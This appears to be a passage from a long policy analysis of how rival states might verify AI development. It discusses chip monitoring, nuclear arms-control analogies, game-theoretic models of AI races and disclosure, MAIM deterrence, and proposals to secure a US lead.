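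Baker's answer is to build the monitoring into the chips, for example with a log that reveals any tampering. The log would have to show that a chip had followed the rules without exposing its software or data. Under New START, a later American–Russian treaty, inspectors similarly counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Anthropic's redactions in the METR study show that such limited disclosure is much harder when the secret is what outsiders want to measure.

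Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) suggests judging a new monitoring technology by three effects: how much a state can see without the monitored state's help, whether the monitored state can control what it reveals, and how easily it can hide things. A satellite lets a state see more without help, but gives the monitored state little control over what it reveals. A good chip log would give the monitored state that control, but would not help find unregistered chips.

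Baker concludes that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale training to a level they have managed before. To do so, they would need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips and start with an incomplete system that they can easily strengthen. The IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors, then expanded to all declared facilities and finally to undeclared ones. This history is encouraging, but the last step came only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. A decisive AI lead might leave nobody able to improve the rules afterwards.

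One precedent has also weakened since Baker wrote. New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*), which left American and Russian strategic nuclear forces without a binding transparency arrangement.

### Where the analogy fails

Counting uranium and plutonium works so well because making this material is the hardest part of building a bomb, and even an excellent design is useless without it. In AI, however, a better algorithm can partly replace chips, and developing one may take very few of them.

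The amount of compute that matters also changes much faster than the amount of nuclear material. The IAEA assumes that a bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, and some critics think its figures for nuclear material are two to eight times too high. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls eightfold in less than two years, so a limit that was safe when two governments signed an agreement could soon be far too high.

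Software is also much easier to copy than a warhead. The weights of a model with 200 billion parameters take up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a 10-gigabit connection can send them in just over five minutes, so an inspector's count of copies could be out of date within hours. In this respect, AI is more like a biological weapon than a nuclear one, since a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample. But a model needs chips to run, so counting chips can still limit how many copies a state uses at once.

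Inspectors also lack a good instrument for measuring what a model might do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Methods for examining an AI model's internals can't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. A capability evaluation comes closest, but it shows only the capabilities that testers managed to elicit.

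Time may be the most important difference. The IAEA inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. A hidden site with 500,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in about six days, so several runs could fit between monthly inspections. If a cheat's research moved at five times the ordinary speed, a three-month interval would add twelve months to its lead. Building the site takes much longer than completing a training run, so inspectors would have the best chance of catching it before it started running.

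In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection must be much better when cheating is faster, and the model may still understate the problem for AI. It assumes that everyone immediately learns when a state acquires its new weapon, because the state gains bargaining power by revealing it. A developer or government that hid its success could keep benefiting from an agreement while using its new AI system to build a more capable one.

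The IAEA's inspections are also a poor guide to monitoring the countries leading in AI. They exist mainly to verify that states without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep theirs. American–Soviet arms control agreements are a closer parallel, since they applied to the two strongest powers. But their inspectors visited only declared facilities, and each side relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones.

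Those agreements also had a political basis that AI may lack. A separate article in War on the Rocks, which applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI, calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A state with thousands of warheads could tolerate some uncertainty about its rival's total, because a few hidden warheads would not change the outcome of a war. If a small hidden lead in AI could grow into a lasting monopoly, neither side could safely tolerate that much uncertainty.

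## Models of a race in which rivals know each other's position

In the best-known models of AI races, openness makes the race more dangerous only under some conditions, mainly when the rivals are close and a small advantage almost always decides the winner. A developer that learns how close its rival is may then sacrifice safety for speed, when it would have been more careful without knowing. In newer models, where rivals can watch each other and respond over time, hidden progress usually makes restraint harder.

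### How the original model works

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

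A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds another's victory. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake a fully careful leader by taking risks, but if μ is 10, risk-taking seldom decides the race.

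Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They solve the model for three levels of knowledge.

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety. Lowering it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance at *s* = μ/(*en*).
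- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble.
- If every team knows all the capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

The third rule comes from the leader's need to keep the second team from overtaking it. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it about a 20% chance of a payoff of 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is worth about the same. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

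Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if μ is small | Chance of disaster if μ is large |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − μ/(*en*), for μ < *en* | 0 |
| Their own | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], for μ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/[(*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>] |
| All capabilities | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], for μ < *e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/[*e*(*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>] |

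### An example with two teams

When two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, a team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/1.5.

| Capabilities | Gap | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 60% |
| 1.2 and 0.3 | 0.9 | 20% | 0% |

Disclosure triples the danger in the first race and removes it in the second, so its average effect depends on how often each kind of race occurs. For these values, the formulas give an average danger of 1.5<sup>2</sup>/(3 × 2<sup>2</sup>), or 19%, when teams know only their own capability, and 23% when they also know their rival's. The result changes with the importance of skill and the level of enmity.

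| Enmity (*e*) | Highest capability (μ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer for any μ below about 1.7 and more dangerous above it. If enmity falls to 0.25, the crossover rises to about 2.2. At the maximum enmity of 1, public information is never safer and is more dangerous for any μ above 1.

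The crossover exists because, as μ grows, the risk of a reckless winner falls faster when teams know only their own capability than when everything is public. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The probability that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ<sup>2</sup>. When everything is public, the winner is reckless if the top two teams are close in capability, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

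The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* goes further than these results, stating that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. But the body of the paper includes cases where public information is safer, which can happen when skill matters little and enmity is low. In every case, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who did not know how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models constantly and can't return to that ignorance. A disclosure rule would move them from knowing their own capability to knowing everyone's, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns.

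The prediction for very close races is too extreme to take literally. If two teams have exactly equal capabilities and know it, the formula gives a safety of zero and certain disaster, because the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

### What changes when luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same structure but let the team with the lower score sometimes win. If *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

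*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>).

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The variable *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a better score leads to victory. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50. As *m* increases without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

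In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example (enmity of 0.9, μ = 1.44), public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Luck makes the largest difference when rivals know they are nearly level. In a decisive race between them, a small cut in safety almost guarantees victory, so both are tempted to make it, but the same cut adds little to the chance of winning if the outcome depends partly on luck. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's strength responds less to how much luck matters, because it was already gambling.

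Openness need not be much more dangerous than secrecy, even in a very decisive race. For the same enmity and μ, the formulas for a race without luck give about a 49% chance of disaster whether each team knows both teams' capabilities or only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. They therefore favour public information early and private information late. This is a problem for the proposal to disclose AI capabilities, because a hidden lead is most worrying late in the race. If automated AI research makes progress faster and more predictable, decisiveness may rise just when rivals most need to know who is ahead.

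In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Every kind of race becomes more dangerous if the loser's work is risky too. Each side then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them, and the loser is usually the weaker and less careful side. This assumption seems closer to AI, where a company in second place can still lose control of a powerful model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and the country rushed its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race with its rivals. These cases fit the idea that revealing a close race can speed it up, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence for the model.

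### Restraint can depend on seeing what a rival does

In both of these models, each team chooses its level of safety once, and then one team wins. No team can slow down on condition that a rival does the same, so the models leave out one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady pace. If either firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can keep to the safe pace without a contract, because each expects that if it goes faster, the other will start racing.

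That threat is weaker if a breach stays hidden. Suppose outsiders learn of a firm's progress only after a delay *L*, when it deploys its model. If the safe pace is a fraction *g* of the maximum speed, a firm that secretly works at maximum speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. With a safe pace of half the maximum and a delay of six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed.

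The delay before firms see each other's progress matters only at intermediate levels of danger. If the danger is low, the firms race whatever the delay. If it is high enough, each firm keeps to the safe pace out of self-interest. In between, mutual restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, and the limit is sensitive to the level of danger. With a safe pace of half the maximum, a constant disaster rate and the profit values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, raising the disaster rate from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles the longest delay at which restraint survives. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking internal models before deployment.

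The benefit of more openness does not always grow gradually. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can permanently stop development but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster, even though each would prefer that both stop. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops.

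In one example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. This example can be used to show the effect of faster news, taking the model's unit of time as a year.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| Somewhat more than 28 months | The firms may stop together, or may race until disaster |
| Between about 7 and 28 months | They always race until disaster |
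| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first is worthwhile, so both racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

When the delay is in the middle range, each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When the delay is below seven months, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon. The exact figures come from illustrative values, but the pattern suggests that annual reports might lead firms to wait for each other, while continuous monitoring would let them stop.

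Knowing the gap is also useful in other models that include agreements. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that know who is ahead and can choose a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead them to do so. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, this bargain avoids a race only for certain sizes of gap, so both sides presumably need a fairly good estimate of it.

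### Correcting a false belief

Disclosure can correct a mistake about who is ahead, an effect that the simple models tend to merge with its other effects on a race. In both original models, teams may be uncertain about a rival, but their estimates are right on average. Real governments can be badly wrong, as the United States was when it believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

The effect of learning a rival's true position depends on the direction of the leader's mistake. In the two-team example, the leader is at 1.2 and the rival is at 0.3. If the leader wrongly believes that the rival is at 1.0, it chooses a safety of 0.4 to protect a lead that is not under threat. Learning the truth cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to zero. But if the rival is at 1.0 and the leader thought it was at 0.3, learning the truth gives the leader a reason to cut its precautions.

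The race for the atomic bomb shows that correcting a belief about a rival's progress is valuable but has limits. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for the Manhattan Project, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But by the time it was clear that Germany would lose the war, there were other reasons to continue the project, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it went on taking unnecessary risks.

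Shared evaluation and compute figures should be good at correcting large mistakes of this kind. They are less useful for small ones, because the measurement errors may be as large as the gap.

### Alarming a laggard

Accurate disclosure can also increase danger, because a company that learns it is behind may work faster or take more risks to catch up. This differs slightly from the original model, in which the leader wins and takes the fatal risk because it knows a rival is close behind. News of a close race can therefore lead both the leader and the company behind it to act more dangerously.

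Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race when they know their rival's position. Participants played repeated rounds in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased the chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

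The evidence for this effect is fragile. The experiment was designed to test the effects of risk level and attitudes to risk, and found no effect of either. The effect of position came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. When both players had just chosen safely, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A rival's last move was a better predictor, and players were more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had done so. This suggests that showing companies their rivals' precautions might matter more than showing them their rivals' scores. The experiment did not vary what players knew, so it can't show whether secrecy would have made them safer.

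*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) describes an AI company that finds a danger in its own model and must choose whether to warn the people who could protect against it. A rival that hears the warning may infer that the company has made a technical advance and speed up. Advanced companies have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

In Ding's numerical example, a company gains 4 from issuing a warning, before the cost of preparing it. If the rival then speeds up, an advanced company loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. Among companies that have found a danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the less advanced ones issue a warning, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Advanced companies, which are the most likely to have a hidden lead, are therefore less likely to disclose voluntarily.

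The warnings still reduce the chance of an accident slightly in this example, because the protection outweighs the extra speed. Ding shows that this is always true if a company's only benefit from warning others is a lower risk of accident, since it would stay silent if a warning raised that risk. Large outside rewards can reverse the result by encouraging warnings that alarm rivals more than they protect anyone. A legal duty to publish would not guarantee a lower risk either, because companies would have to warn even when they expected the warning to do more harm than good.

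In the example, adding a confidential channel for reporting to the defenders makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. About a third of the advanced companies that report use the confidential channel, and the rival never sees those reports. But more advanced companies report in total, so the share that warn publicly still rises, from 18% to 21%. The rival also learns as much about a company's progress from a public warning as it did before.

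Rivals can also become alarmed without official disclosure. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If companies respond like this to rumours, a formal report may not speed them up much more. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals already race about as hard as they can, a report would have almost no effect on their speed.

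### Helping a laggard catch up

The third effect is to make the laggard more capable. Neither original model includes this effect, because each team's capability stays the same whatever it learns, but it can still be explored by narrowing the capability gap. In the two-team example with public information, narrowing the gap from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves the chance of disaster at zero, because the leader still feels secure. Narrowing it from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the chance to 60%.

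Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar result with a different argument in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, depending on the size of the market.

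How much a disclosure helps a lagging rival depends on what it contains. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, but those spies had obtained designs. A test score shows that a capability is possible, which may be enough to redirect a rival's research, but it doesn't show how to achieve it. A compute figure reveals even less about methods. Publishing scores and compute totals should therefore alarm rivals much more than it helps them imitate the leader. Sharing the models themselves would help rivals imitate more than it alarmed them if it weakened the motive to race, as some advocates expect.

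These models also count only accidents as harm. In them, a race is safest when the leader is so far ahead that nobody can threaten it, which is the situation the proposal for openness is meant to prevent. A company with such a lead might take every precaution against an accident and then use its AI to seize power. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, this would count as a success. Helping a laggard catch up may increase the risk of an accident while reducing the risk of domination, and the models can't show which effect matters more.

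### Adding a regulator

The original models also include no one who can require precautions. If a regulator in the two-team example could enforce a safety of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster would be at most 10%, even if the teams knew that they were almost level. Neither team would need to fear that the other would go below that minimum, so much of the danger from public information would disappear.

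A regulator could also receive the test results without publishing them. Each team would still know only its own capability, but the regulator could see which team needed the closest attention. This would avoid much of the alarm, provided the regulator could also measure precautions. A capability evaluation alone would not show whether a team had cut its safety from 0.9 to 0.4.

No one can impose such a minimum on states. They would have to agree on one and verify it, and confidential reports to each government would leave each state uncertain about the other. The case for telling a rival state about a lead therefore depends heavily on whether the two can agree to slow down. If they can't, and the race is close and decisive, the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* applies most strongly.

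## Two other strategies: deterring a runaway project and securing a lead

Openness is only one proposed defence against a decisive lead. Rival states could instead threaten to sabotage any project that was about to produce one, or the United States and its allies could try to stay so far ahead that no hostile government gains one first. It is hard to threaten sabotage without the knowledge of a rival's progress that openness would provide. Securing a lead requires less of that knowledge, but everyone outside the leading country, and most people inside it, would have to trust whoever held the lead.

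### How mutual sabotage would work

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a state with sole control of superintelligence to be able to dominate its rivals, and perhaps to disarm their nuclear forces. The rivals would see this coming and would rather disable the project than wait for it to succeed. The strategy tries to turn that impulse into a predictable sequence:

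1. Each state watches the other's AI projects, at first mainly by spying.
2. It warns the other what it will not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.
3. If the other state goes ahead, the response escalates in stages, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Each stage leaves time to back down.
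4. Fear of sabotage gives both states a reason to accept inspections and agree on limits.

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off. That depended on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting before a rival finishes its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that MAIM need only hold off a bid for dominance for some years while states build something easier to verify. Plan A's threat to destroy a cheat's data centres is a treaty version of the same idea.

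*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely deterrence is to work if the United States leads and China makes the threats. Delaney, who wrote it, sees a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are personal judgments, but 25% is low for a main safeguard. The first figure assumes that China can follow American progress closely, partly because American companies have weak security.

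### Deterring what a rival cannot see

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger and that each side can see an attack coming. Automated AI research has no such obvious starting point. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate the speed-up from automation. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information.

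*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes that American officials might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence and start a conflict. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new design that made far better use of them. Arnold's example of a missed signal is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. R1 did not put China ahead, but officials could likewise miss a model that did.

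More spying may not solve the problem, because many companies and sites do frontier work, and a government that catches a spy can't easily tell whether the spy was measuring its progress or stealing its methods. The threat of sabotage gives the leading state another reason to hide its strength, and Arnold expects it to spread false information to do so. Without verification, deterrence could therefore make hidden leads more common.

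In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis raises a further problem, timing. Developers approach automated research in small steps, none of which seems worth a conflict, and by the time they reach it, rivals may have little time left to respond. Suppose a rival finds out three months after automated research begins. It has nine months for warnings and escalation if the leader needs a year to turn that research into dominance, but no time at all if the leader needs only three months.

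Abecassis also finds the strategy circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can watch these more easily, but states would have to stop well short of dangerous AI and give up some of AI's benefits.

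### Acting on weak evidence

A simple calculation shows why the quality of the evidence matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that a rival really is about to achieve dominance, *D* the loss if it does, *q* the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *W* the expected cost of sabotage, including the risk of war. Sabotage is worthwhile only if *pqD* is greater than *W*, which means

*p* > *W* / (*qD*).

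If *W* is a fifth of *D* and sabotage works half the time, a state should act only when it is more than 40% sure.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival is making a bid for dominance, and that when a bid is real, the available evidence would raise an alarm 80% of the time.

| Evidence | Chance of a false alarm if the rival is doing nothing unusual | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
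| Spying alone | 20% | 17% |
| Spying and inspections | 2% | 68% |

With spying alone, a state that needs to be 40% sure before acting would never act, so its threat would not be credible. A more frightened state, willing to act when only 15% sure, would attack after the first alarm and be wrong about five times in six. Inspections make the cautious state's threat credible and the frightened state much less likely to attack by mistake. Even with inspections, almost a third of alarms would be wrong, which is a good reason to start with a warning.

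Real governments might not be this calm. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an earlier warning, made with two colleagues at the research organisation RAND, that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also doubts that either country could disable hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states will be left with only missile strikes to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable.

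Openness could prevent an attack based on a mistaken suspicion, but it could also make an attack more likely by revealing that a rival's AI really is undergoing an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

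### What Hendrycks says in reply

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their strategy. They argue that frightened states would spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, and that agreed warnings and stages of escalation should make mistakes less likely than if each government improvised.

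They also think critics ask for too much precision. They say most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the country's power grid. The point about vague threats is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection, because a rival might not learn about automated research until much later, whereas everybody would notice a national blackout.

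Hendrycks and Khoja also think that if a state fortifies its AI projects and ignores demands for openness, others can be confident that its intentions are hostile. Iraq is a warning against that inference, because American officials misread its obstruction of inspectors in the same way.

The two sides disagree less about verification than they appear to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They mention chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which could eventually supplement spying. They argue that governments won't rush to adopt such measures without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage would provide one.

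This seems to be the best argument for MAIM, and it partly answers the charge of circularity. States could begin with cautious threats based on what they can already see, then bargain for better information. But deterrence would then be a possible route to openness rather than a replacement for it. Delaney likewise thinks the arrangement's survival "depends crucially on verification", because a state that doubts its rival will be tempted to break the deal first. Verification also depends on deterrence, since learning about a rival's lead doesn't protect a state that can't respond.

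Some critics of MAIM would make AI projects harder to observe. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each strengthens its intelligence and its defences, which could include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Dispersal would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also help a state hide chips. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving any country sudden dominance. If he is wrong, the hidden infrastructure would be a serious problem.

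### A lead in the right hands

Anthropic would rather make sure that democracies are ahead. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and their government uses nearly equal AI for repression, hacking and military power. At the time, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more.

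Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay close mainly by getting around American restrictions. Some use smuggled chips. Others rent chips in data centres abroad, which American export law allows because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese developers also use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, more money to enforce them, and a law making clear that this kind of distillation is illegal. It also wants American developers to share more information with each other and with the government, and the United States to promote its AI abroad.

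The target is roughly the lead that the difference in compute would produce. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute needs about 26 months to match what the leader can do today. If efficiency grows ninefold every year, the developer needs about 13 months. These figures assume that Chinese efficiency improves as fast as American efficiency and that China adds no chips. More chips would shorten the lead, and keeping American methods secret would lengthen it.

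A long lead could be useful because it gives the leader time to be cautious. If the leader drops to half speed while its rival stays at full speed, a 12-month lead lasts two years, but a three-month lead lasts only six months. Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. This agrees with the race models in which close rivals take the most risks.

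American policy has so far been mixed. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some AI chip sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, then approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 that December. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the administration also held back new export controls for fear of upsetting a trade truce. In Raschka's comparison, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the public frontier, so the United States does not yet seem close to a 12-month lead.

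### Who would have to trust the leader

The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic targets could be dangerous even if it were not secret. It falls within the range of 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo guessed might be enough for domination. China's leaders would have to believe that the United States would not use such a lead against them.

An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes probably wouldn't reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would reassure none of them. Delaney explains that once the United States had a decisive advantage, the usual international pressures could no longer make it keep its promise. One possible remedy is to train American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint. China would also want to check the training. Rendall and colleagues fear that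 seeking a lead could provoke the race that the United States wants to win. In their view, China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

The American public would need to trust the leader too, because a two-year lead over China would not protect Americans from a small group that abused the most powerful AI. Anthropic says that responsibility for transformative AI should rest with democratically elected governments, but in practice a few companies would hold the lead. The paper's main policy recommendations concern chips, copying and exports, and none would let voters or legislators check how those companies used it. Anthropic separately gave METR access, but the public saw only a heavily redacted result.

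Efforts to secure a lead also affect openness. Developers worried about distillation have a reason to restrict access to their models, which makes independent testing harder. Anthropic says that Chinese developers, too, seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If that continues, CAISI will lose its easiest way to measure Chinese progress. Export controls could help, because enforcing them requires records of who owns chips and where they are, and inspectors would need the same records to find an undeclared data centre.

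### Using trade to slow both sides

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks their prospects "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, however, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal, meaning an agreement on how fast to develop AI, if it would leave China permanently in second place. In October, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, Goldstein and Salib proposed that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling", or trade restrictions that would hold China back, to bring it into a deal that binds both countries.

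A government that knows about a lead can respond with, for example, a trade restriction. This is much less likely than sabotage to start a war, so a government can reasonably use it on weaker evidence. In the formula above, suppose that a restriction costs a hundredth of *D* and has a one in ten chance of working. It would then be worthwhile above 10% certainty, so the 17% alarm that could not justify sabotage would justify a restriction. A government can also lift a restriction if the alarm turns out to be false.

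But trade pressure works slowly. A new ban on chip sales doesn't affect the chips a rival already has, so it would do little to stop a project three months from success. China can also retaliate. Inside Retail's *Inside China's expanding economic toolkit targeting the US* lists measures Beijing had taken since October 2025, including tighter licensing of rare earth exports and penalties for foreign companies that move supply chains out of China. Beijing had also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, which should gradually weaken some American threats.

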